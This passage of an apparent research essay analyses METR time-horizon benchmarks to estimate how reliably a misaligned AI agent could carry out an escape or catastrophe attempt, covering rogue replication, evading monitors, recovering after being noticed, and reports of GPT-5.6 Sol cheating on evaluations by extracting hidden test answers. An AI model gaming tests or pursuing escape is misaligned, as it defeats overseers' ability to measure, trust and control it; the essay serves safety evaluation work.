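Moss distinguishes two meanings of an 80 percent horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an AI has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it would complete 80 percent of randomly chosen tasks of that length. At 50 percent the two are equal, because unusually hard and easy tasks balance out. At 80 percent they differ, because an easy task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21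 minutes and a marginal horizon of 48 seconds. METR's figure was about 15 minutes.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's figure was already closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to the results of all tasks at each length, including the unusually hard ones, so failures on those tasks pull the curve down. For the newest model in Moss's original analysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa compared METR's 42 minutes with a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of 5 minutes. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to equate METR's method with the typical horizon, but he doubted that it measured the marginal horizon either.

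Barry, who had built his own Bayesian model, agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right one to report. But his 80 percent horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were far below METR's. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks that no human had completed under timed conditions. METR's researchers estimate the length of these tasks themselves, and only about five of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human time. If an estimate is too low, the task may look unusually hard for its length.

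Barry's later note for METR supports that suspicion. He found that about one in five estimates differed from the true length by more than a factor of four. Some of the variation that Moss attributed to difficulty is therefore probably error in the recorded times. Moss expected the gap between his two horizons to shrink if he modelled those errors.

Kwa's reply answers the claim that METR ignores hard tasks, but T80 remains very uncertain. Three analyses of much the same data give results that differ by more than a factor of ten, even though METR's suite contains far more information about 80 percent success than about 99 percent. METR also reads T50 and T80 off the same two-parameter curve instead of measuring T80 separately, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower T80, as METR pointed out in January 2026.

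### Why METR cannot fit a 99 percent horizon

In the same January piece, METR says that time horizons at 99 percent or above cannot be fitted without much larger and better benchmarks. Each band of task lengths would need about 300 highly diverse tasks, and far fewer than 1 percent of them could have faulty labels.

The number 300 makes sense statistically because an agent that fails 1 percent of tasks on average would still pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5 percent of the time. With fewer tasks, even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the agent fails less than 1 percent of the time. METR's current suite has about 230 tasks across all lengths, from one second to more than 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, counted just 14 tasks between one and four hours. An agent with a 95 percent success rate would pass all 14 almost half the time,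 so a perfect score on them could hardly distinguish that agent from one that succeeds 99 percent of the time.

Running each task more times would not solve the problem. METR usually runs a model eight times per task, but results on the same task tend to be the same. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Eight passes on one task are therefore much weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than single passes on eight different tasks. The tasks also have to be diverse and realistic, because 300 similar ones might not include the kind of problem that would make the agent fail in practice.

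Faulty labels would distort results more at a 99 percent success rate than at 50 percent, where they would barely matter. If 2 percent of the tasks are broken, or the grader rejects correct answers to them, even a perfect agent scores 98 percent. It never reaches 99 percent at any task length, so METR would have to report a T99 of zero for every model.

Barry found that models also occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and that these genuine failures strongly affect METR's curve. When he changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became much steeper. The model's T50 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while its T80 almost doubled to over two hours. The steeper curve implies a T99 of roughly 4 minutes, compared with 19 seconds on the original data.

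Human working time may also be a less even measure of difficulty at the lengths where T99 would fall. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI agents and compared it with the time humans take. They report that human time predicts difficulty well on METR's suite, but that the relationship changes shape, and they advise interpreting jumps in time horizon between 2 and 30 minutes differently from jumps elsewhere. For an agent with a T50 of 12 hours, the exponential and log-logistic estimates of T99 are both in that range.

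Some failures may not depend on task length. One of Barry's alternative curves caps the chance of success at 99.5 percent however short the task, an assumption loosely based on research into how often people fail at trivial tasks. This cap would lower T99 in the 12-hour example from 3.6 minutes to 1.6 on the log-logistic curve. With a cap below 99 percent, T99 would not exist. A 99.5 percent cap would hardly affect T50, but it would noticeably lower an agent's chance of completing many trivial tasks in a row.

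## What benchmark success rates leave out

METR measures T50 on tasks where failure has almost no consequences for the agent. A misaligned agent would work under different conditions, some of which would make an equally skilled agent less likely to succeed and others more likely.

### Why METR uses 50 percent

To measure a time horizon at any success rate, METR needs many tasks on which the agent succeeds about that often. The horizon is easiest to measure at 50 percent, because the success rate changes fastest with task length there, so a small error in the rate causes only a small error in the horizon. With the average slope of METR's curve, measuring 49 percent instead of 50 shifts the horizon by about 5 percent, while measuring 98 percent instead of 99 shifts it by more than a factor of two. Using 50 percent also suited the main purpose of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability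 to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which was to find out how fast AI improves. The paper gives a doubling time of 204 days for the 80 percent horizon, almost the same as for the 50 percent horizon, so a stricter success rate would hardly have changed the trend.

T50 can overstate or understate the length of task an agent could carry out in a real attempt. Suppose again that an agent has a T50 of 12 hours. If people notice every failure and allow no retry, they stop half of its 12-hour attempts. If failures go unnoticed and the agent can retry with little effort, it can take on much longer tasks. On METR's curve, it has a 23 percent chance of completing a 48-hour task, so ten independent tries would give it a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

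Repeated tries at the same task are not fully independent. METR looked at repeated runs of GPT-5, which has a T50 of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes half its runs on the mixed third, five tries at a randomly chosen task raise its chance of at least one success from 50 to 66 percent. If the tries were independent, they would raise it to 97 percent.

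### Tasks that forgive mistakes

Kwa and colleagues list several ways their tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with another autonomous agent, it seldom has to make a limited resource last, and its surroundings typically stay the same unless it changes them. Very few tasks penalize a single mistake, except for submitting an answer too early. This is partly because such penalties would have made it more expensive to collect human working times.

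An attempt to cause a catastrophe would leave less room for error in all these respects. Security staff might change passwords or close a security gap while the agent was working. Servers cost money, and a stolen password may work only once. The agent might not be able to erase a record of its actions that had already reached another machine.

METR's scores also don't measure how the agent reached its result. In the transcripts that Kwa and colleagues read, agents using an unfamiliar programming interface typically guessed the commands and opened the documentation only after an error, even in runs that succeeded. METR counted those runs as full successes, though each may have contained several wrong guesses, any of which could have set off an alarm on a monitored network. Newer models may guess less, but a higher success rate would not show whether they do.

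The agents also did badly when they could not easily check whether a solution was right. A covert agent would often be in that position, because it would have no easy way to find out whether anyone had noticed it.

Familiarity with a system matters too. Kwa and colleagues gave agents and outside contractors real programming jobs from METR's code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The simplest job, adding comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and the models failed it in every one of about 30 runs. In general, the contractors' times predicted the agents' success better than the maintainers' times did. A step that takes an insider five minutes might therefore be as hard for an agent new to an organisation's systems as a task of an hour or more. An agent that already worked in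 those systems every day might be at less of a disadvantage.

### Messiness and irreversible mistakes

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such differences matter. Two contractors and a researcher rated the "messiness" of METR's longer tasks, giving one point for each of 16 factors, such as a novel situation or a need for real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, each additional point lowered the average success rate by roughly 8 percent. However, progress was no slower on messier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the more and the less messy tasks.

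One of the 16 factors is whether irreversible mistakes are likely. A task qualifies if someone at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field would have more than a 20 percent chance of permanently lowering their achievable score during the first half of the work. Another factor is whether the agent would find it difficult to return the task to its starting state. Kwa and colleagues report how success varied with the total score across all 16 factors, but not with either of these two alone, so their analysis does not show how much more often agents fail when they cannot undo a mistake. Separate results would still have covered only mistakes that lose points, because none of the factors is about whether the agent is noticed.

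A real attempt could easily be messier than anything METR tested. An agent trying to escape would probably be in a novel and changing situation, with limited resources, irreversible mistakes and no easy way to start again. It would have to gather information first and face opponents who exploited its weaknesses, and it couldn't reliably check its progress or tell which events it had caused. Those are nine messiness factors, one more than METR's messiest tasks had.

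The penalty of 8 percent per point may be too high for newer models, because the researchers chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time. What will make a particular task harder is also difficult to predict. In one experiment, the task was to find a fact in a collection of files, and Kwa and colleagues replaced the file names with meaningless ones. Human working time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34 to 50 percent. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", but the file's title was "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact words, found nothing, and guessed. When the instructions no longer named the report, o1 searched more widely and found it more often. Obstacles that slow down a human intruder may therefore do little to stop an AI.

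### Weak skills in a mixed plan

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, but an attempt to cause a catastrophe may need other skills. In July 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks from different fields. The leading models had a T50 of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, mathematics competitions and science questions. Their T50 was 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use (operating ordinary programs and websites as a person would). If that ratio held for an agent with a T50 of 12 hours in software, its T50 for visual computer use would be 7 to 18 minutes.

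The ratio was a rough estimate. For one of the two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld, METR had only overall scores and had to assume how quickly success fell with task length. The OSWorld paper found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 percent of the failures, which better tools might prevent. AI agents were also improving at computer use about as fast as at software tasks, though they were roughly two years behind. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Physical work was harder still. In January 2026, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

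Time horizons would be much longer in other fields. Epoch AI, a research institute, cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that applies METR's approach to chess. The chess programs of the early 1990s would have had a time horizon of hours or days by this measure, although they could only play chess.

Even within software, the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's T50 without the public tasks. It fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the recalculation excluded a few machine-learning tasks that involve optimising a result, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at.

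An agent with excellent software skills could still fail at one step in a field where it is weak. For example, it might write a program to copy itself and then get stuck on the web form for renting a server. But it might get around the form by renting the server through a programming interface or paying a person to fill it in. A weakness in one field protects people only if every plan that could otherwise work requires skill in that field.

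### Does a successful cheat count as a success?

A success rate also depends on what the testers accept as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made trial submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

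The model's T50 depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | T50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. According to the Transformer news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

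A run in which the model cheats and gets caught is hard to classify. The cheating shows that the model can get around restrictions, which a misaligned agent would need to do. But METR detected it, and if people detected a similar trick during an attempt to cause a catastrophe, it would be a visible failure and perhaps a final one. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore the better guide to what the agent could do under close monitoring, while the 270-hour figure is the better guide to what it might do if nobody checked.

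Neither figure applies exactly to an attempt to cause a catastrophe. METR deliberately looks for cheating and could read the model's raw reasoning, so ordinary monitoring might catch less. The model may also have made little effort to hide what it was doing, and an agent that tried harder to hide might get caught less often. Any cheating that METR missed counts as a success in all three figures.

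Cheating had made much less difference seven months earlier. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an AI monitor to check 385 runs. The monitor, which had caught 95 percent of known examples of cheating by other models, flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the T50 from about 2 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

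### Humans fail too

A required success rate of 99 percent may be higher than what people achieve. Barry cites research suggesting that humans fail at trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 tries. If errors were independent, a person would complete 100 trivial steps without a mistake only 37 to 61 percent of the time. People still finish projects with thousands of steps because they can usually correct their mistakes.

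METR's human testers did not come close to 99 percent success on longer tasks, and their T50 was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues think that figure is artificially low. They paid testers for up to eight hours per task and would have expected a T50 of around eight hours. But the payment scheme gave testers a reason to guess quickly or to give up and start another task, and some testers lacked the right expertise.

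*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with these testers instead of with a fixed success rate. A model's human-relative horizon is the longest task length at which it is still more reliable than they are. On METR's curves, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length t rises. If a is the height of the line at t = 1 and b is its steepness, the lines for the model and the humans cross at

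log t = (a_model − a_human) / (b_model − b_human)

GPT-5's T50 is only 2 hours 17 minutes, but its crossing point is about four and a half hours. The human testers were more reliable on tasks longer than that. The post estimates that the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while T50 doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The faster growth comes partly from the formula. When the two lines are almost equally steep, the denominator is close to zero, so a small change in either slope moves the crossing point a long way. The humans' line had a steepness of 0.38. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a steepness of 0.58 and a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5 had a steepness of 0.40 and a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking that last number literally.

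It also shows how much a model's horizon depends on the human testers. METR's curve implies that they would complete 22 percent of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people completed 50 percent, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would drop to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to the post, the date at which models overtake humans on tasks of every length would move only from September to December 2026. That forecast assumes that the steepness keeps improving. A reader objected that steepness had shown no consistent trend before Opus 4.5, and the author replied that the trend across all companies became statistically significant only with that model.

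Being more reliable than a human is not enough when one visible failure can end the attempt. Extending METR's human curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3 percent, so a model could beat it and still fail 19 times out of 20. The post itself acknowledges that a fixed success rate is more suitable when a model has to meet an absolute standard. Human error rates are more relevant to whether an attempt is caught, since the people who watch for alarms also make mistakes.

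### The reliability levels in METR's risk evaluations

METR's risk evaluations have relied on T50 and T80 instead of T99. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max considers two abilities that METR expects to come before a serious risk of AI takeover. One is speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other is "rogue replication", in which an AI acquires the resources to run independently of humans and prevents them from shutting it down.

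METR measured a T50 of about 2 hours 40 minutes and a T80 of about 30 minutes. Its deliberately aggressive projection of OpenAI's progress over the following six months gave a T50 of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To allow for other projection methods, METR set an upper bound of 20 hours, which it still judged too low for a model to pose a catastrophic risk in either way. The report gives no T50 at which METR would become concerned. METR had earlier reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5, which had a T80 of 26 minutes.

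Agents with a T50 of 20 hours would succeed at half of the tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and fail more than half of longer ones. Their T80, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, would be about a quarter as long, so they would also fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. Reviewing and correcting an AI's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it, so researchers could not work ten times as fast unless they left most of the code unchecked. An agent trying to replicate would have to avoid discovery by police and fraud-prevention teams. METR expected this to require "significant robustness and reliability" in much more complex operations.

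METR also expected agents to do worse outside the benchmark. Earlier agents had solved hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR thought the model's poor reliability made sophisticated sabotage of the evaluation less likely, since its T80, the length of task it could complete 80% of the time, was unlikely to be above two hours.

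These arguments are strongest for an agent that has to complete one long operation without much help, and weaker for one that can fail unnoticed and try again. METR acknowledged that AI systems might contribute to a takeover without either ability, for instance by sabotaging work at AI companies.

By June 2026, METR could no longer rely on time horizons to judge the capabilities of a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the three estimates for that model were above 20 hours, and METR trusted none of them. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report. METR still considered limited capability a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than alignment, though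 it expected alignment to matter more as models improved.

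## How reliability changes as models become more capable

Limited capability becomes a weaker barrier to a successful attempt with each new model. How much weaker depends on whether reliability also improves, which can mean several things. Models clearly succeed more often than they used to at tasks of a given length. Their success curves could also become steeper, so that T99 grows faster than T50, but there is no clear sign of this. They could also become more consistent when they repeat a task, but agents still often succeed in one run and fail in the next.

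### Success at a given task length

In METR's original data, T50 and T80 doubled at almost the same rate. If that continues, the success curve moves towards longer tasks without changing shape, and the success rate on any given task rises. With METR's average slope, each doubling of T50 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. An agent that completes a task 80 percent of the time would complete it 88 percent of the time after one doubling, 96 percent after three, and 99 percent only after more than five.

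METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. In that case, raising the chance of success at the same attempt from 50 to 99 percent would take about six doublings of T50 on the exponential curve, eight on the log-logistic and ten on the Weibull with k = 0.6. If the curve became steeper as models improved, the increase would take fewer doublings, and people would have less time to learn from failed attempts.

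METR's current suite gives these pairs:

| Model | T50 | T80 | T80 as a share of T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 37 s | about 1/6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 10 min | 1/6 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 1/7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 1/8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 1/10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 1/6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 1/4 |
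| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 1/5 |

T80 as a share of T50 shows no steady trend over three years. The values up to Opus 4.5 date from before March 2026, when METR fixed a statistical mistake. The fix lowered recent models' T50 by up to 20 percent and generally raised T80, so the older shares are probably slightly too low.

A model with a longer T50 can have a shorter T80. Opus 4.6 has twice the T50 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter T80. On METR's curves, Gemini 3.1 Pro is more reliable than Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than about two hours. Extending the curves to 99 percent gives a T99 of nearly four minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 seconds for Opus 4.6. A misaligned agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro might therefore have a better chance than one based on Opus 4.6 at a short attempt that allows no errors, although it looks much weaker by T50.

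Some of that contrast may come from errors in the recorded human times. In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry estimated the effect of these errors by adding more random error to the times, seeing how the results changed, and extrapolating back to no error. This adjustment reduced Opus 4.6's T50 to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its T80 to 1 hour 16 minutes, which makes its T80 one sixth of its T50, the same ratio as GPT-4's. Barry stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain. But he also found that a single slope for all models predicts unseen results best, which suggests that many of the differences in the table are noise.

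Changes to the tasks can also look like progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new suite, which raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and changed or removed tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. On the original suite, Opus 4.5 had a T50 of 4 hours 49 minutes and a T80 of 27 minutes, so its T80 was one eleventh of its T50, compared with one eighth on the new suite. Mythos Preview's T80 is seven times as long as Opus 4.5's T80 on the original suite, but only about four times as long when both are measured on the new one.

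Few pairs of time horizons are available for newer models. As of August 2026, METR's page listed no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR does not trust its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In Weibull fits to METR's results, the overall hazard fell by orders of magnitude from the oldest models to the newest, but the shape parameter k showed no clear relation to a model's capability. If k stays constant, T99 will remain the same fraction of T50 as models become more capable. But k also reflects how much tasks differ in difficulty, so agents could be getting better at avoiding errors late in a task even if k does not change.

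### Agreement between repeated runs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, it divides reliability into four dimensions with a total of twelve measures. Consistency is how closely repeated runs of a task agree in their results, actions and costs. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety, defined narrowly, is how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

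The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks, many of which involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which others had found errors. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made the tools fail with a probability of 20 percent.

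Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. An attempt to escape human control would probably be more like GAIA, where agents deal with the open internet and can fail in more ways.

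Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. Newer models broke the rules less often, and their average confidence came closer to their average success rate. Most models already performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but rewording the instructions still sharply reduced several models' accuracy on GAIA.

Models made less progress at distinguishing the tasks they got right from those they got wrong. On GAIA, this ability stagnated or got worse. On τ-bench it generally improved, but most models' confidence was still almost no help in judging whether a particular answer was right. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A misaligned agent would need this ability to build a plan from steps it could rely on. However, Rabanser and colleagues asked for the agent's confidence after each task, so they did not test whether agents could identify risky steps in advance.

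Models also remained inconsistent across repeated runs. Rabanser and colleagues scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Smaller models often scored as high as larger ones or higher. Rabanser and colleagues think that larger models may vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

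This may be partly because an agent that always fails gets a high score. If a model improves from zero successes in five runs to four in five, its score falls from 1 to 0.36, even though it has become far more dangerous if the task is a step in an attempt to cause a catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that low accuracy can make a model look consistent on hard tasks.

Low consistency is also less of a problem for a misaligned agent than for a business that needs the same answer every time, because it does not change the chance of succeeding in a single attempt at a randomly chosen task. Consistency matters more if the agent can rehearse, because success in a harmless setting reliably predicts success in the real attempt only if the agent's results are repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different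 order, so even a well-rehearsed plan might go differently in the real attempt.

They also consider the objection that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a model that never fails, but argue that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks, so models will remain far from perfect on them. This argument is weaker for attempts to cause a catastrophe, which do not get harder just because models improve. If security stays the same, an agent that keeps getting better will eventually succeed consistently.

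The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and the researchers used a language model to judge safety. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random their outputs are, to zero where possible, and they warn that this may overstate how reliable agents would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy.

### Why small gains per step matter

Small gains in accuracy per step can let an agent complete much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could keep a running total, which required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to the total.

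They tested seven open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept the total correct for much longer than smaller ones. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total correct for 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. Models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add, so the difficulty was mainly in keeping track of the total.

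Earlier mistakes caused new ones even in large models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at the hundredth turn when all the earlier answers in their history were correct, but they did worse when some were wrong. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling models to check their previous total gave mixed results, because some ran out of room for text and others made mistakes while checking.

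Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers with 80 percent accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to success rates per step of about 99.81, 99.95 and 99.99 percent. An improvement of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would then be enough for GPT-5 to complete 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

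Sinha and colleagues found that larger models were more reliable, whereas Rabanser and colleagues often found them less consistent. They used different tasks and measures. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, which has one correct value at each turn, so knowing several ways to reach it doesn't help, and a model that is consistently wrong scores zero. An attempt to cause a catastrophe would probably involve both routine steps, such as copying files in the right order, and choices between approaches. Greater size should help with the routine steps, but it might make an agent's behaviour more variable where it has to choose.

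Keeping a running total is much simpler than real work, and Sinha and colleagues note that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real tasks. Their measure also gives no credit for correcting a mistake. They read published records of failed runs to see whether earlier errors cause later ones in more realistic settings. They estimated that this appeared to happen in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on a shopping benchmark and 48 percent on a simulated household benchmark. Judging whether each step was correct was subjective, and all the models were from 2025 or earlier.

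### Do agents fail at random on long tasks?

Trying again helps a misaligned agent only if its errors are at least partly random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random by running each question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across runs, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that differs between runs. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

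The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer and took more actions. Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were still more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar.

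As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors overall. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They did the research in summer 2025, so the models are old by current standards.

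Critics dispute what the measure shows. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that a model can score as highly incoherent while making almost no errors. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of a millionth would have an incoherence close to 1, but that would not be evidence that it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, the experiments do not settle whether the paper's conclusion is correct.

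Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when an agent makes fewer random errors. Suppose total error falls from 0.4 in an older model to 0.04 in a newer one, while incoherence rises from 50 to 90 percent. Variance still falls, from 0.2 to 0.036.

The critics also argue that the paper's assumptions exclude AIs that deceive people to pursue their own goals. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that such an AI would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want. But this measures error against the goal people intended, while a misaligned agent's reliability depends on how often it falls short of its own goal. Such an agent could pursue its goal consistently while making random mistakes, and people might see a string of odd accidents and miss the goal behind them.

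### What would show that reliability is catching up

A longer T80 alone would not show that reliability is catching up, because T50 is growing too. A rise in the ratio of T80 to T50 over several generations of models, measured on the same tasks, would be stronger evidence. On METR's curve, if that ratio rose from one sixth to one third, T99 would become ten times as long, going from about 2 minutes to 19 for an agent with a T50 of 12 hours. If the curve's shape stayed the same, T50 would have to double more than three times to produce the same gain.

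To become more reliable, agents would have to solve every time the tasks they now solve only sometimes. The share of tasks that an agent solves in every run would measure this better than a consistency score, which also rises when an agent always fails. Researchers would need many runs, especially of long exercises. If one model completed an exercise in three of ten runs and its successor in six of ten, the difference could easily be luck, because two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

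Fewer failures on very short tasks would be the most direct evidence that models had become more likely to succeed at an attempt that allows no errors. METR finds occasional failures on tasks that should be trivial for a model. On a thousand varied, correctly labeled short tasks, an agent with a 1 percent failure rate would fail about ten, and an agent with a 0.1 percent rate would fail about one, so a test of this size would usually distinguish them. Only the agent with the lower rate could usually complete 100 such steps in a row.

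## Recovering from errors, and from being noticed

An agent that makes occasional errors can still complete an attempt if it recovers from them. Suppose a misaligned agent is preparing to copy itself to an outside server. It overwrites a configuration file with the wrong contents and emails an engineer to ask for access it has no reason to need. The agent can restore the file from a backup. It can also send the engineer an explanation, but it can't undo the first email once she has read it. What happens next depends on whether she ignores it, asks a colleague or reports it.

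Restoring the file is task recovery, and carrying on after the engineer becomes suspicious is exposure recovery. Researchers have measured task recovery in several ways, and their results range from under 20 percent to about 70 percent. None of these studies included an observer who could shut the agent down, so they provide almost no evidence about exposure recovery.

### Noticing an error, finding its cause and repairing it

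An agent usually has to notice an error and find its cause before it can repair it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested these abilities separately on 500 school mathematics problems, using three old models. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong, but corrected only 27 percent when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10 percent but corrected 29 percent, so a model can sometimes fix an error by solving the problem again. Li also asked the models to locate their errors, then gave them those locations as hints. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected far fewer errors with the hints than without, perhaps because they had identified the wrong steps.

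In longer tasks, an error can stay hidden until its cause is hard to trace. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed runs by six agents on long computer tasks. Typically, 17 steps passed before an error became apparent. In one run, the user wanted his usual restaurant order. The model Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3, but the error became apparent only at step 43, when the model falsely reported that it had finished.

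Hu and colleagues then had each agent resume its own failed runs, at points up to 25 steps after the error, without telling it that anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the error most often, 44 percent of the time when resumed five steps after it. GPT 5.5 completed the task most often. When resumed 20 steps after the error, it succeeded in at least one of three tries in 25.5 percent of cases. Starting from scratch, it completed 85 percent of the simpler tasks the researchers had used to build the long ones.

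Noticing the error helped only a little. On average across the six agents, 15.6 percent of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the error and 12.2 percent when it did not. Agents often identified a problem but left it in place or repaired only some of its consequences. Finding the cause also seems to get harder with time. Agents could see only their last 20 screenshots, so the original mistake dropped out of view between 20 and 25 steps after it happened. Over that interval, GPT 5.5 noticed more errors (21 percent, up from 16) but completed fewer tasks (19 percent, down from 25.5). Hu and colleagues suggest that the damage had become easier to see but its cause harder to work out.

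### Recovery with and without outside feedback

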